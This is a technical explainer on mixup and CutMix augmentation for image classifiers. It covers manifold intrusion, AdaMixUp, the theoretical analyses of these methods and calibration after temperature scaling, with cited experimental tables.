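With real images, a network can only approximate this behaviour, because it has to fit the lines between millions of pairs at once. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in whether they had trained with mixup. At points between random pairs of training images, the mixup network less often predicted a class that belonged to neither image. Its gradients with respect to the input were also smaller at these points, so a small change to the image moved its prediction less. But the mixup network had trained on points like these, so the result mainly confirms that it learned what it was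 trained to do.

### Wrong labels become harder to memorise

Suppose a training set contains a photograph of a dog with the label "truck". A network trained without mixup can fit this label by changing its predictions only in a small region around that image. With mixup, the network almost always sees the photograph blended with another image, and the other image keeps changing. To fit the wrong label, it would have to predict a share of "truck" along the lines between the photograph and all of those other images, which is much harder than memorising a single point.

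Zhang, Cisse and colleagues tested this idea by replacing 20% of the training labels in CIFAR-10 with random ones and leaving the test labels intact. They also tried dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the leading remedy for wrong labels. All figures are error rates in per cent:

| Training | Test, best epoch | Test, last epoch | Training images with true labels | Training images with random labels |
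|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 12.7 | 16.6 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Dropout | 8.8 | 10.4 | 5.26 | 83.55 |
| Mixup, α = 8 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 2.27 | 86.32 |

The plain network reproduced nearly all of the random labels. The mixup network matched fewer than 14% of them, not much more than the 10% expected by chance. Mixup also fit the true labels better than dropout did. When 80% of the labels were random, the final test error was 73.9% with plain training and 30.9% with mixup. The mixup and dropout figures come from the best of several settings, whereas plain training had no setting to tune, but this could hardly explain gaps of that size.

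### When a mixture collides with a real example

In the two-point example, all mixtures at the same place have the same label. Their labels can differ if class A has examples at −1 and +1 and class B has one at 0. Suppose the code draws ordered pairs uniformly with replacement, so each of the nine pairs has probability 1/9. Let α = 1, so every mixing ratio is equally likely. Consider a point at distance $t$ to the right of 0, with $t$ between 0 and 1. The left side is a mirror image.

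Two kinds of mixture land there:

- Mixtures of B with the A at +1. Two ordered pairs produce them, and they spread evenly over an interval of length 1. A mixture at $t$ contains a share $1-t$ of B, so its label gives B a probability of $1-t$.
- Mixtures of the two A examples. Two ordered pairs produce these as well, but they spread over an interval of length 2, from −1 to +1, so they are half as dense. Their label gives B a probability of 0.

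The other five pairs never reach $t$. Three combine an example with itself and stay in place, and two combine B with the A at −1 and land to the left of 0. Around $t$ there are thus two mixtures of B and A for every mixture of A and A. The prediction with the lowest average cross-entropy is the average label:

$$p(B \mid t) = \frac{2\,(1-t) + 1 \cdot 0}{2+1} = \frac{2(1-t)}{3}$$

B wins where this exceeds one half:

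$$\frac{2(1-t)}{3} > \frac{1}{2} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad 1-t > \frac{3}{4} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad t < \frac{1}{4}$$

A boundary halfway between the classes would be at $t = 1/2$, so mixing the two A examples halves B's region. Even right next to B's example, the best probability for B is only 2/3.

Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, named this problem manifold intrusion. The manifold is the set of valid inputs, such as all images that show a digit. Intrusion occurs when a mixed example is itself a valid input, but its true label differs from the mixed label it was given. In one of their examples, a blend of a handwritten 1 and a handwritten 5 looks like an 8 but is labeled half 1 and half 5.

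Intrusion is especially damaging to a rare class that lies between two clusters of a common one. If A has two examples at each outer point and B still has one at 0, the same calculation gives $p(B \mid t) = (1-t)/2$. This is below one half at every $t$ above 0, so B loses its whole region except the single point 0.

A larger α also makes the problem worse. With the original three examples and α = 2, the best probability for B is $8t(1-t)/(9t+1)$, which stays below 0.47. This is because more of the A–A mixtures, which are labelled A, land near 0, where B's own example is.

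### Can a network still fit its training data?

Mixing B with itself gives a correct label at exactly 0, while an A–A mixture has zero probability of landing there. A function that could jump would therefore predict B with certainty at 0 and with probability 2/3 right beside it (for α = 1). Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training*, proved that the mixup optimum always fits a finite training set if such jumps are allowed. But neural networks are continuous, and a network that cannot change its prediction fast enough has to trade off fitting the label at 0 against fitting the labels beside it.

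Chidambaram and colleagues trained a two-layer network on the same three-point arrangement. At the middle point, which belongs to B, the network assigned A a probability of 0.156 with α = 1, 0.603 with α = 32 and 0.650 with α = 128, so it misclassified that training example at the two larger values. This is consistent with the calculation above. As α grows, the A–A mixtures concentrate at 0, where they outnumber B's pairing with itself by two to one, so the best probability for A approaches 2/3. Chidambaram and colleagues also constructed datasets on which mixup fails at α = 1.

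They proved that the problem disappears if no training example lies on a line segment that has an example of another class at one end. The mixup optimum then fits every training example and is continuous at each one. Three points on a line violate this condition, but photographs with thousands of pixels almost never line up so exactly.

A test on images used an 18-layer network trained with mixup on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with α = 1024, which makes nearly every mixture half and half. The network's accuracy on the original training images stayed within one percentage point of plain training, even though mixup pairs only one example per epoch with itself on average.

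### Learning which mixtures to avoid

Guo, Mao and Zhang proposed to avoid intrusion by learning a separate range of mixing ratios for each pair of images. Their method, AdaMixUp, adds two networks to the classifier and works as follows:

1. For each pair of images, a range generator outputs the lower end $a$ and the width $\Delta$ of an interval between 0 and 1.
2. The code draws a number $\varepsilon$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and uses $\gamma = a + \Delta\varepsilon$ as the mixing ratio. Writing the draw this way lets gradients pass back to the generator.
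3. The classifier trains on the mixture and also on unmixed images.
4. An intrusion discriminator, which shares all but its last layer with the classifier, learns to tell mixtures from real images.
5. The generator and the discriminator both adjust to lower the discriminator's loss. If a mixture passes for a real image, the loss is high, and training moves the range towards mixtures that are easier to recognize.

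The following results are error rates in per cent. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The ImageNet runs used small crops to save computation.

| Dataset | Plain training | Mixup | AdaMixUp |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| SVHN | 4.50 | 3.80 | 3.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.53 | 4.24 | 3.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.6 | 21.14 | 20.97 |
| CIFAR-100, a fifth of the training images | 28.47 | 29.39 | 26.72 |
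| ImageNet, small crops | 53.00 | 54.89 | 49.17 |

AdaMixUp had the lowest error on all eight datasets that Guo, Mao and Zhang tried, including four on which mixup with its default α did worse than plain training. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it learned narrow ranges of mixing weights close to one half, averaging 0.484 to 0.513 for CIFAR-10. On SVHN, the range was about 0.92 to 0.94, which leaves the images almost unmixed. Mixing as many as four images lowered the error further, to 3.21% on CIFAR-10 and 20.29% on CIFAR-100.

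It is less clear that avoiding intrusion produced these gains. Without the discriminator, AdaMixUp's error on CIFAR-10 was 3.83%, so more than half of the improvement over mixup remained. On CIFAR-100, its error was 24.75%, much worse than ordinary mixup's. Unlike standard mixup, AdaMixUp also trains on unmixed images alongside the mixtures. Guo, Mao and Zhang report training every model for 400 epochs, but their CIFAR-10 errors for plain training and mixup match, to two decimal places, those that Zhang, Cisse and colleagues published for 200 epochs. If Guo, Mao and Zhang reused the older figures, part of the gain may come from longer training.

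Chidambaram and colleagues also dispute that intrusion explains why large values of α hurt accuracy on these datasets. They generated an epoch's worth of half-and-half mixtures and measured how close any of them came to a real image from a class not in the mixture. The smallest distances were 11.4 for MNIST, 17.7 for CIFAR-10 and 12.9 for CIFAR-100. A deep network can change its prediction completely over much shorter distances, so it can fit both the mixtures and the real images.

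This is good evidence that mixup doesn't stop a network from fitting these training sets. It is weaker evidence about test accuracy, because pixel distance is a poor guide to whether two images look alike. A blend of a 1 and a 5 can be far from every 8 in the dataset and still have the strokes a network uses to recognize an 8.

### Mixup as a penalty on slope and curvature

*How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) showed that the mixup loss is approximately the loss without mixup plus terms that depend on the network's slope and curvature. In the two-class version, $f(x)$ is the logit for class 1, $p_i$ is the predicted probability that example $x_i$ belongs to class 1, and $y_i$ is its label, 0 or 1.

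Because the loss for a mixed label is the weighted average of the two ordinary losses, it stays the same on average if the code instead picks one of the two labels at random, with probability equal to its share. Each mixture then amounts to an example $x_i$ that keeps its own label but has moved part of the way towards a random training example $r$:

$$x_i + u\,(r - x_i), \qquad u \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha, \alpha+1)$$

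The average of $u$ is $\alpha/(2\alpha+1)$, so examples move a third of the way on average when α = 1 and a seventh of the way when α = 0.2. Expanding the loss in powers of $u$ and keeping the first two orders gives

$$L_{\text{mixup}} \approx L_{\text{plain}} + R_1 + R_2 + R_3,$$

where

$$R_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[u]}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top(\bar{x} - x_i),$$

$$R_2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[u^2]}{2n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\;\mathbb{E}_r\!\left[\bigl(\nabla f(x_i)^\top(r-x_i)\bigr)^2\right],$$

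$$R_3 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[u^2]}{2n}\sum_i (p_i-y_i)\;\mathbb{E}_r\!\left[(r-x_i)^\top\nabla^2 f(x_i)\,(r-x_i)\right],$$

and $\bar{x}$ is the average training example.

$R_2$ is never negative and penalises steep changes in the logit, but only along directions that lead to other training examples, whereas weight decay shrinks the weights regardless of the data. The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ makes $R_2$ strongest for examples where the network's prediction is uncertain. $R_1$ grows with the rate at which the logit shifts away from the correct class as the input moves from $x_i$ towards the average example, so it discourages large logits and can contribute to underconfidence. $R_3$ depends on curvature and can have either sign.

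The expansion is most accurate for small steps, and moving a third of the way to another image is not a small step. Zhang, Deng and colleagues found that the approximate loss stayed close to the true one for a linear model and a two-layer network, but they tested this only on "two moons", a toy dataset of two interlocking half-circles. Many networks are also piecewise linear, with zero curvature everywhere except at the joints between pieces. $R_3$ is then zero, and the expansion misses any bend between $x_i$ and $r$.

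A smaller slope should make a network harder to fool with an adversarial example, an input altered slightly to change the prediction. Zhang, Deng and colleagues proved that, once a model classifies its training data correctly, the approximate mixup loss is an upper bound on the approximate loss under small attacks. The bound covers attacks only up to a size that depends on the training example with the least favourable angle between input and gradient, and this size can be tiny.

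Mixup's protection against adversarial attacks was also limited when Zhang, Cisse and colleagues measured it on ImageNet. When an attack took one step along the network's own gradient, the error was 90.7% with plain training and 75.2% with mixup. When it took ten smaller steps, the errors were 99.9% and 99.6%, so mixup does not protect against an attacker who knows the network.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues used the same terms to bound the gap between training and test loss. For linear models, the bound depends on the number of dimensions in which the data vary, whereas the bound for a standard weight penalty depends on the total number of input dimensions. The advantage is therefore large only if the data vary in relatively few dimensions.

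### When the classes are far apart

Mixup can also help a network find a better boundary when the training data contain little information about where it should be. Chidambaram and colleagues trained a two-layer network on a version of two moons with a wide gap between the classes. With plain training, the network separated the moons almost entirely by their horizontal position. With mixup, the boundary curved between them, both at α = 1 and at α = 1024.

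Oh and Yun (2023), in *Provable Benefit of Mixup for Finding Optimal Decision Boundaries*, studied how mixup helps a linear classifier find the best boundary between two Gaussian clouds of data with the same shape and opposite centres. That boundary depends on the clouds' centres and shape, because the classifier should give less weight to noisier inputs. As the clouds move apart relative to their width, fewer examples fall near the boundary. They proved that the number of examples plain training needs then grows exponentially with the separation $\kappa$, while the number mixup needs grows only with $\kappa^2$, because mixing examples from opposite clouds creates points near the boundary.

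They found that CutMix needs even fewer examples in this setting, and that the number does not grow with the separation, but that the boundary it converges to can be wrong. Suppose the class centres are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Taking the first coordinate from one class and the second from the other gives points near (1, −1), labelled half and half. To predict one half there, the classifier has to give both coordinates equal weight, even if the second is much noisier. Mixup keeps the right boundary on average, because all its mixtures of the two centres lie on the line between them, so the relative weights can still depend on the noise.

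Even for linear models, mixup does not always improve on plain training. Chidambaram and colleagues proved that the two methods almost always produce the same boundary on random data with many more dimensions than examples.

### What CutMix provably learns

The wrong boundary that CutMix learns in the linear model seems hard to reconcile with its success on photographs. Oh and Yun (2024), in *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning*, offer an explanation based on a model in which an image consists of separate patches. Each image contains:

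- one patch with a feature that identifies its class, such as a cat's face or tail;
- one patch with strong noise, which is unrelated to the class apart from a faint trace of a common feature;
- background patches with weaker noise.

Some features are common, some rare and some extremely rare. A network can fit a training image by learning its feature or by memorising its noise, but only learning the feature helps it classify new images. How fast the network learns a feature depends on how many images contain it, and how fast it memorises a noise patch depends on the strength of the noise. Oh and Yun choose these quantities so that the network learns common features fastest, followed by strong noise, rare features, background noise and extremely rare features.

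With plain training, the network soon learns the common features, then fits the remaining images by memorising their strong noise. The loss is then so low that the gradients almost vanish, and the rare features stay unlearned. Cutout removes the strong noise from some copies of an image, which gives the network time to learn the rare features. But Cutout can't remove all the background patches at once, so the network still memorises these before it learns the extremely rare features. On test images whose feature it has not learned, the network does no better than chance between the two classes.

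If 80% of images have a common feature, 15% a rare one and 5% an extremely rare one, the formulas Oh and Yun proved give a test accuracy of 1 − 0.20/2 = 90% for plain training and 1 − 0.05/2 = 97.5% for Cutout. With CutMix, the accuracy approaches 100%. In simulations with these frequencies, the networks learned the kinds of features the theorems predict.

A network trained with CutMix learns the extremely rare features because the labels depend on the share of patches from each class. If an image has eight patches, replacing any one of them with a patch from the other class changes the label by one eighth, whether the patch contains a common feature, a rare one or only noise. Oh and Yun proved that the loss is lowest when every patch of a training image contributes equally to the output. The network therefore has to learn every feature, however rare. It also memorises the noise in its training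 images, but this does little harm in their model because new images have new noise. In the linear model, the same tendency towards equal weights led to the wrong boundary because both coordinates carried information about the class and one was noisier.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The network has two layers and one trainable unit per class, and there are only two classes.
- Features are exactly perpendicular to one another and to the random noise, and each fits within one patch. In photographs, a cat's face can cross the edge of a rectangle.
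- CutMix swaps scattered patches instead of a solid rectangle, although Oh and Yun state that other choices lead to the same conclusion.
- The number of training images is far smaller than the number of values in one patch. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each.
- Even the extremely rare features appear in a fair number of training images. The theorem does not cover a feature that appears only once or twice.

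The guarantee for CutMix is also weaker in that Oh and Yun proved only that training reaches a nearly perfect network at some point, whereas their results for plain training and Cutout hold from a certain point until the end of training. Their theorems don't cover how CutMix compares with mixup. Oh and Yun cite separate work in which mixup learned rarer features than plain training did in a similar model, with the benefit arising early in training.

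### How to spot intrusion in practice

Training loss is a poor guide to intrusion because soft labels keep it high whether or not intrusion occurs. A better check is to compare each class's accuracy on unmixed training images with that of a network trained without mixing. If accuracy is lower in a few classes and falls further as α rises, intrusion is a likely cause. If accuracy is lower by a similar amount in all classes, it is more likely that the network is too small or the training schedule too short for that α.

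An engineer can find the mixtures responsible by generating an epoch's worth and looking up the real images nearest to each one, as Chidambaram and colleagues did. Distances between the features of a network trained without mixing should match visual resemblance better than pixel distances. The search should also include the classes in the mixture, which Chidambaram and colleagues left out, because a mixture that is 60% dog and 40% cat may be close to a real photograph of a cat.

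Another way is to train a classifier without mixing, run it on the mixtures, and list those for which it confidently predicts a class missing from the label. This check also covers mixtures of two images from the same class, which caused the trouble in the three-point example. Such a classifier can behave erratically between real images, so a person has to review the results. The label is wrong if the reviewer also reads a blend of a 1 and a 5 as an 8, but if the classifier predicts "frog" for a grey blur, the prediction is probably wrong.

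CutMix can produce similar conflicts when the pasted rectangle contains only background, such as the carpet in the earlier example. Looking at a few dozen mixtures with their labels shows how common this is in a dataset.

*A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (2024) describes a U-shaped error curve on many datasets, where the error of networks trained with mixup falls at first but rises again after very many epochs. One proposed explanation is that mixing adds noise to the labels, which the network fits only after learning the clean patterns. Long schedules did help on ImageNet, so long runs can still be worthwhile if validation accuracy is monitored.

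The remedy depends on which pairs collide. In the three-point example, lowering α from 1 to 0.2 moves the edge of B's region only from 0.25 to about 0.28, although little more than a third as many mixtures land there to constrain the model. Leaving out same-class pairs moves the edge to 0.5, the correct position. Guo, Mao and Zhang instead expected that including same-class pairs would make intrusion less likely. That is plausible when each class forms a single cluster, but not when a class has several clusters with another class between them. If the collisions come from pairs of different classes, as with the 1 and the 5, leaving out same-class pairs won't help, and the options are to exclude those class pairs or restrict their mixing ratios. Combining mixup with outlier exposure can also cause collisions with real outliers.

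## Measuring and correcting calibration after mixing

Mixing lowers a network's confidence, which can correct overconfidence or cause underconfidence. Temperature scaling can correct the average error in either direction with almost no extra work. A fair test of mixup therefore compares it with plain training twice, first on the raw outputs and then after temperature scaling both networks.

### The procedure

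1. Before training, set aside a few thousand labelled images.
2. After training, run the network on these images without mixing them, and store the logits.
3. Compute the ECE, and also the average confidence minus the accuracy. A positive difference means that the network is overconfident on the whole, and a negative one that it is underconfident.
4. Find the temperature $T$ that minimises cross-entropy on the same images.
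5. Divide the logits of a separate test set by $T$ and compute the ECE and the difference again.
6. Do all of this for a network trained without mixing, and compare.

The corrected probabilities are

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.67. A temperature of $T = 2$ lowers this to 0.51, and $T = 0.5$ raises it to 0.87. A network trained without mixing usually needs a temperature above 1, while one that strong mixing has made underconfident needs a temperature below 1.

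The held-out images used to fit the temperature must be unmixed. The network is supposed to have low confidence on mixtures, so a temperature fitted to them would correct its confidence on mixtures instead of on ordinary images.

A single temperature cannot correct every calibration error. In the example from the background section, 600 predictions had confidence 0.95 and were right 90% of the time, while 400 had confidence 0.70 and were right 80% of the time. If the classifier has two classes, a temperature of 0.61 raises the second group's confidence to the correct 0.80 but also raises the first group's to 0.99. The ECE falls from 0.07 to 0.055, the lowest any temperature can achieve. The temperature that minimizes cross-entropy is 1.18, which gives an ECE of 0.066. The error left after scaling is the part that differs between groups of inputs, and it can vary a lot between two networks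 with the same raw ECE.

### Mixup before any correction

Thulasidasan and colleagues trained several standard networks on small images for 200 epochs, with and without mixup, and compared their ECE without temperature scaling. They also tried label smoothing and a loss that penalises concentrated predictions. Mixup generally had the lowest ECE of these methods. For an 18-layer ResNet they report:

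| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95.12 | 0.023 | 78.28 | 0.049 |
| Mixup, α = 0.4 (CIFAR-10) or 0.5 (CIFAR-100) | 96.16 | 0.019 | 79.57 | 0.035 |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 96.04 | 0.10 | 79.54 | 0.091 |
| Label smoothing of 0.1 | 95.51 | 0.089 | 79.08 | 0.066 |

The improvement at the smaller α is modest. On CIFAR-100 it may be smaller than it looks, because the same paper's comparison with manifold mixup lists an 18-layer mixup network with the same accuracy, 79.57%, but an ECE of 0.047. At α = 1, accuracy hardly changes, but the ECE on CIFAR-10 is more than four times that of plain training.

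Their experiments suggested that ECE is lowest when α is between 0.2 and 0.4. They also tracked the overconfidence error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy and weights each by its confidence. In the two-group example, the first group contributes 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0285 and the second contributes nothing. The overconfidence error kept falling as α rose, even after the networks had become underconfident, so choosing α by this measure alone will give a value that is too large.

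To find out whether mixup's calibration benefit comes from the mixed images or the mixed labels, Thulasidasan and colleagues blended images as usual but gave each blend the single-class label of the image it was closer to. This version did not show the calibration benefit of full mixup. Extra variety in the images is therefore not enough to prevent overconfidence, and much of the benefit comes from the mixed labels.

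Mixup's calibration benefit lasted through long training. Over 1,000 epochs, the loss fell almost to zero with plain training but stayed well above that with mixup, and mixup's ECE did not drift upwards. Manifold mixup was less well calibrated than mixup after the same number of epochs. On CIFAR-100 with the 18-layer network, its ECE was 0.22 after 200 epochs and took 2,000 epochs to reach 0.06.

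On ImageNet, mixup improved calibration over plain training but did not always beat label smoothing, a simpler method. It calibrated ResNeXt-101, a 101-layer network, better than label smoothing did, but with ResNet-50 the expected calibration error (ECE) was 3.2% with mixup and 1.8% with label smoothing.

### Why α = 1 leads to underconfidence

Thulasidasan and colleagues connect underconfidence at large α with manifold intrusion, but the softness of the labels is a more direct cause. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, explain it with a decomposition that they take from earlier work by Carratino and colleagues. Swapping the two images of a pair doesn't change the mixture, so let $x_i$ be the image with the larger share, and let $\bar\lambda$ be the average of that share. With $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ for the average training image and label,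 every mixture can be written as

$$\tilde x = \bar x + \bar\lambda\,(x_i - \bar x) + \text{noise}, \qquad \tilde y = \bar y + \bar\lambda\,(y_i - \bar y) + \text{noise},$$

where the noise averages zero over partners and mixing ratios. Mixup thus pulls each image and its label part of the way towards the average of the dataset, and then adds random variation.

With α = 1, the larger share is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, so $\bar\lambda = 0.75$. With ten equally common classes, every entry of $\bar y$ is 0.1. The average label of the main class is then

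$$0.1 + 0.75 \times (1 - 0.1) = 0.775,$$

and each of the other nine classes gets 0.025. The extra 0.025 for the main class comes from partners that happen to belong to it. These are the same labels that label smoothing of 0.25 would produce. At α = 0.4, the average for the main class is about 0.86.

The 0.775 figure is a target for mixed images, and the network can be more confident on clean ones. In the CIFAR-10 experiment at α = 1, accuracy was 0.96 and ECE was 0.10. ECE is at least as large as the difference between accuracy and average confidence, so average confidence was at least about 0.86.

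The label arithmetic gives the direction of the error, but its size has to be measured because mixup fades the images along with the labels. If the network's output changed in a straight line, as in the two-point example of the previous section, the network would reach full confidence at the unmixed image. If its output didn't depend on how faded an image is, it would predict about 0.775 everywhere. A real network falls somewhere between these two cases.

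### The comparison after temperature scaling

Wang and colleagues trained ResNets with 18, 50, 110 and 152 layers on SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They compared plain training with mixup at α = 0.1, 0.5 and 1, which gives 48 comparisons, and averaged three runs for each. According to the paper's appendix, they held out 5,000 training images to set the temperature on SVHN and both CIFAR datasets and 10,000 on Tiny-ImageNet, and computed ECE with 15 bins.

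Before scaling, mixup had the lower ECE in 29 of the 48 comparisons. After scaling, it had the lower ECE in only seven, six of them on CIFAR-100. The results for the 110-layer network, in per cent, are typical:

| Dataset | Plain, raw | α = 0.1, raw | α = 1, raw | Plain, scaled | α = 0.1, scaled | α = 1, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 2.43 | 2.46 | 13.8 | 0.75 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.78 | 2.55 | 10.5 | 0.83 | 1.08 | 0.83 |
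| CIFAR-100 | 11.9 | 5.95 | 7.50 | 2.64 | 1.37 | 3.02 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20.7 | 9.76 | 4.98 | 1.36 | 1.55 | 2.26 |

Wang and colleagues also fitted the temperature directly on the test set, which is not possible in practice but shows the best result that scaling could achieve. Mixup still lost most comparisons, so the problem was errors that no single temperature could remove, rather than a poor temperature from the held-out set.

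The table also shows that temperature scaling affects calibration far more than the choice of training method does. On Tiny-ImageNet, scaling lowered the ECE of plain training by 19 points, while the ECEs of the scaled networks differ by less than one point. On CIFAR-10, mixup at α = 1 was as well calibrated as plain training after scaling and more accurate (96.2% against 94.7%), so calibration is no reason to avoid it there. On Tiny-ImageNet, mixup lowered the accuracy of the 110-layer network from 48.5% to between 42.6% and 43.6%, so those settings suited mixup badly.

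Mixup does better on some datasets when measured by cross-entropy after scaling, because cross-entropy reflects accuracy as well as calibration. For the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, it was 0.89 with plain training and 0.82 to 0.85 with mixup. On Tiny-ImageNet it was 2.28 with plain training and 2.59 to 3.44 with mixup. The results also depend on the correction method. Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy of held-out predictions in the same bin. With this method, the 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 had an ECE of 0.74% with plain training, 0.59% with mixup at α = 0.1 and 6.14% at α = 1.

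### Do soft labels cause the remaining error?

Wang and colleagues suspected that the soft labels were the cause, and trained four altered versions of mixup to test this. The table shows the average change from plain training across the four networks, in percentage points. ECE is measured after temperature scaling, and lower is better.

| Version | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
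|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixup, α = 1 | +0.13 | +1.53 | +0.10 | +3.55 |
| Images and labels pulled towards the average, no noise | +0.91 | −1.01 | +2.24 | −3.92 |
| Labels mixed, images unmixed | +0.78 | −0.21 | +1.56 | +1.50 |
| Images mixed within a class, one-class labels | −0.11 | +0.08 | −0.69 | −1.12 |
| Images mixed across classes, one-class labels | −0.21 | +0.64 | −0.53 | +0.18 |

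After scaling, both versions with soft labels and no proper image mixing were worse calibrated than plain training, while both versions with one-class labels were better calibrated. However, the one-class versions lost most of mixup's gain in accuracy.

This seems to contradict Thulasidasan and colleagues, who found little calibration benefit from mixing images under one-class labels, but they looked at raw outputs. A network trained on one-class labels can be overconfident by a similar amount on all its inputs, which a single temperature easily corrects. Soft labels reduce the average error during training, but may also make the network's confidence on easy images too similar to its confidence on hard ones. In a two-class problem, temperature scaling does not change how predictions rank by logit gap, so it cannot restore a ranking lost during training.

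Label smoothing fits this account. In the appendix, smoothing of 0.1 raised the scaled ECE of the 18-layer network from 0.65% to 1.39% on CIFAR-10 and from 2.56% to 3.38% on CIFAR-100. This result is relevant to current ImageNet recipes that combine label smoothing with mixup and CutMix.

Focal loss fits less well. It also discourages high confidence, because it gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently, but on CIFAR-100 its strongest settings more than halved the scaled ECE of the same network, to 1.04% in the best case. Some ways of discouraging confidence are therefore not harmful, and the way soft labels do it may matter.

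### Mixing images while keeping one-class labels

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, mixup inference in training, mixes the images but trains on the original labels. It assumes that the network's logits for a mixture are the weighted average of its logits for the two images. The code mixes the same pair twice, with ratios $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, and gets the logits $z_1$ and $z_2$. Under the assumption,

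$$z_1 = \lambda_1 z_a + (1-\lambda_1) z_b, \qquad z_2 = \lambda_2 z_a + (1-\lambda_2) z_b.$$

These are two equations with two unknowns, and solving them gives

$$z_a = \frac{(1-\lambda_2)\,z_1 - (1-\lambda_1)\,z_2}{\lambda_1-\lambda_2}, \qquad z_b = \frac{\lambda_1 z_2 - \lambda_2 z_1}{\lambda_1-\lambda_2}.$$

Suppose the ratios are 0.8 and 0.2, and the logit for "dog" is 5 on the first mixture and −1 on the second. Then $z_a = (0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 1)/0.6 = 7$ and $z_b = (-0.8 - 1)/0.6 = -3$. The code applies the ordinary loss to $z_a$ with the first image's label and to $z_b$ with the second's.

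The two ratios should be far apart. With ratios of 0.55 and 0.45, the formula for $z_a$ multiplies any error in $z_1$ by 5.5, compared with 1.33 for 0.8 and 0.2. Wang and colleagues therefore require the ratios to differ by more than 0.5 in their main version, which also separates and remixes the features after each block of the network.

After temperature scaling, the method's average ECE was 0.04 points below plain training on CIFAR-10 and 0.53 points below on CIFAR-100. Its accuracy was 1.41 and 3.38 points higher, slightly less than the gains from ordinary mixup at α = 1. On SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet, where ordinary mixup at α = 1 lowered accuracy on average, the method raised it by 0.41 and 1.83 points. Wang and colleagues state that the method's raw outputs are badly calibrated, so it suits only projects that can spare labelled images for fitting a temperature.

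They also tried undoing the mixture at test time. The code mixes each test image with 15 random partners, recovers the image's logits each time and averages them. For the 110-layer mixup network on CIFAR-100, this lowered the scaled ECE from 3.02% to 1.39%. But it multiplies the compute needed for every prediction, and an ensemble of separately trained networks did at least as well with the same compute.

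### When theory favours mixup

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, proved that mixup lowers ECE when a model has many parameters relative to its training data. Working through the model shows that their result is consistent with that of Wang and colleagues, although the two can appear to conflict.

The data come from two Gaussian clouds in $p$ dimensions with centres $\theta$ and $-\theta$ and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The labels are $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. From $n$ examples, the classifier estimates the centre and then the log-odds of class 1:

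$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad \text{log-odds}(x) = \frac{2\,\hat\theta^\top x}{\sigma^2}.$$

Noise in the estimate makes $\hat\theta$ too long, which makes the log-odds too large. If $\sigma$ and the length of $\theta$ are both 1, the log-odds are too large by a factor of about $1 + p/n$.

If both classes are equally common in the training set, replacing the examples with mixtures multiplies the estimate by the average of $\lambda^2 + (1-\lambda)^2$. For the usual Beta(α, α) distribution,

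$$\hat\theta_{\text{mixup}} = \frac{\alpha+1}{2\alpha+1}\,\hat\theta.$$

At α = 1 the factor is 2/3, which has the same effect as a temperature of 1.5. This is the right correction when there are half as many parameters as examples. With one parameter per hundred examples, the right temperature is about 1.01, so mixup makes the classifier underconfident. With twice as many parameters as examples, the right temperature is 3, and mixup corrects only part of the error.

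The theorems are consistent with this arithmetic. When $p/n$ lies in a certain range, some mixing distribution lowers ECE, and when $p/n$ is close enough to zero, any fixed amount of mixing raises it. But mixup in this model does the same thing as temperature scaling, so the theorems give no reason to expect a benefit once the comparison includes temperature scaling. They are most relevant to small datasets, where holding out images to fit a temperature uses up a larger share of the training data.

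Zhang, Deng and colleagues also trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. At α = 1, mixup lowered the raw ECE of wide and deep networks and sometimes raised it for small ones. Capacity alone does not determine whether mixup lowers raw ECE, because Wang and colleagues found that the same α raised it from 3.47% to 11.2% for a 152-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. Fully connected networks classify photographs much less accurately than ResNets, so they are probably more overconfident without mixup and have more overconfidence to correct.

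### When one temperature cannot be enough

*On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2023) gives a stronger argument for mixup. It considers overlapping classes, where some inputs could belong to either of two classes and the right prediction for those inputs is a probability of one half for each.

Suppose a task has 100 classes, and two kinds of tree look the same in blurred photographs. A network that has memorised its training labels gives a high logit to whichever tree is the label of the most similar training image, and roughly equal low logits to the other 99 classes. The best temperature for these photographs gives the favoured tree a probability of 0.5 and spreads the other 0.5 over the 99 remaining classes, so the second tree gets about 0.005. The average cross-entropy is 2.99, compared with 0.69 for the right prediction, which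 gives each tree 0.5.

Chidambaram and Ge proved that this problem persists at every temperature, even one chosen with full knowledge of the true probabilities, and that the error grows with the amount of overlap and the logarithm of the number of classes. They assumed that the network fits every training label with a wide margin, treats the remaining classes about equally, and has logits that change little near a training example.

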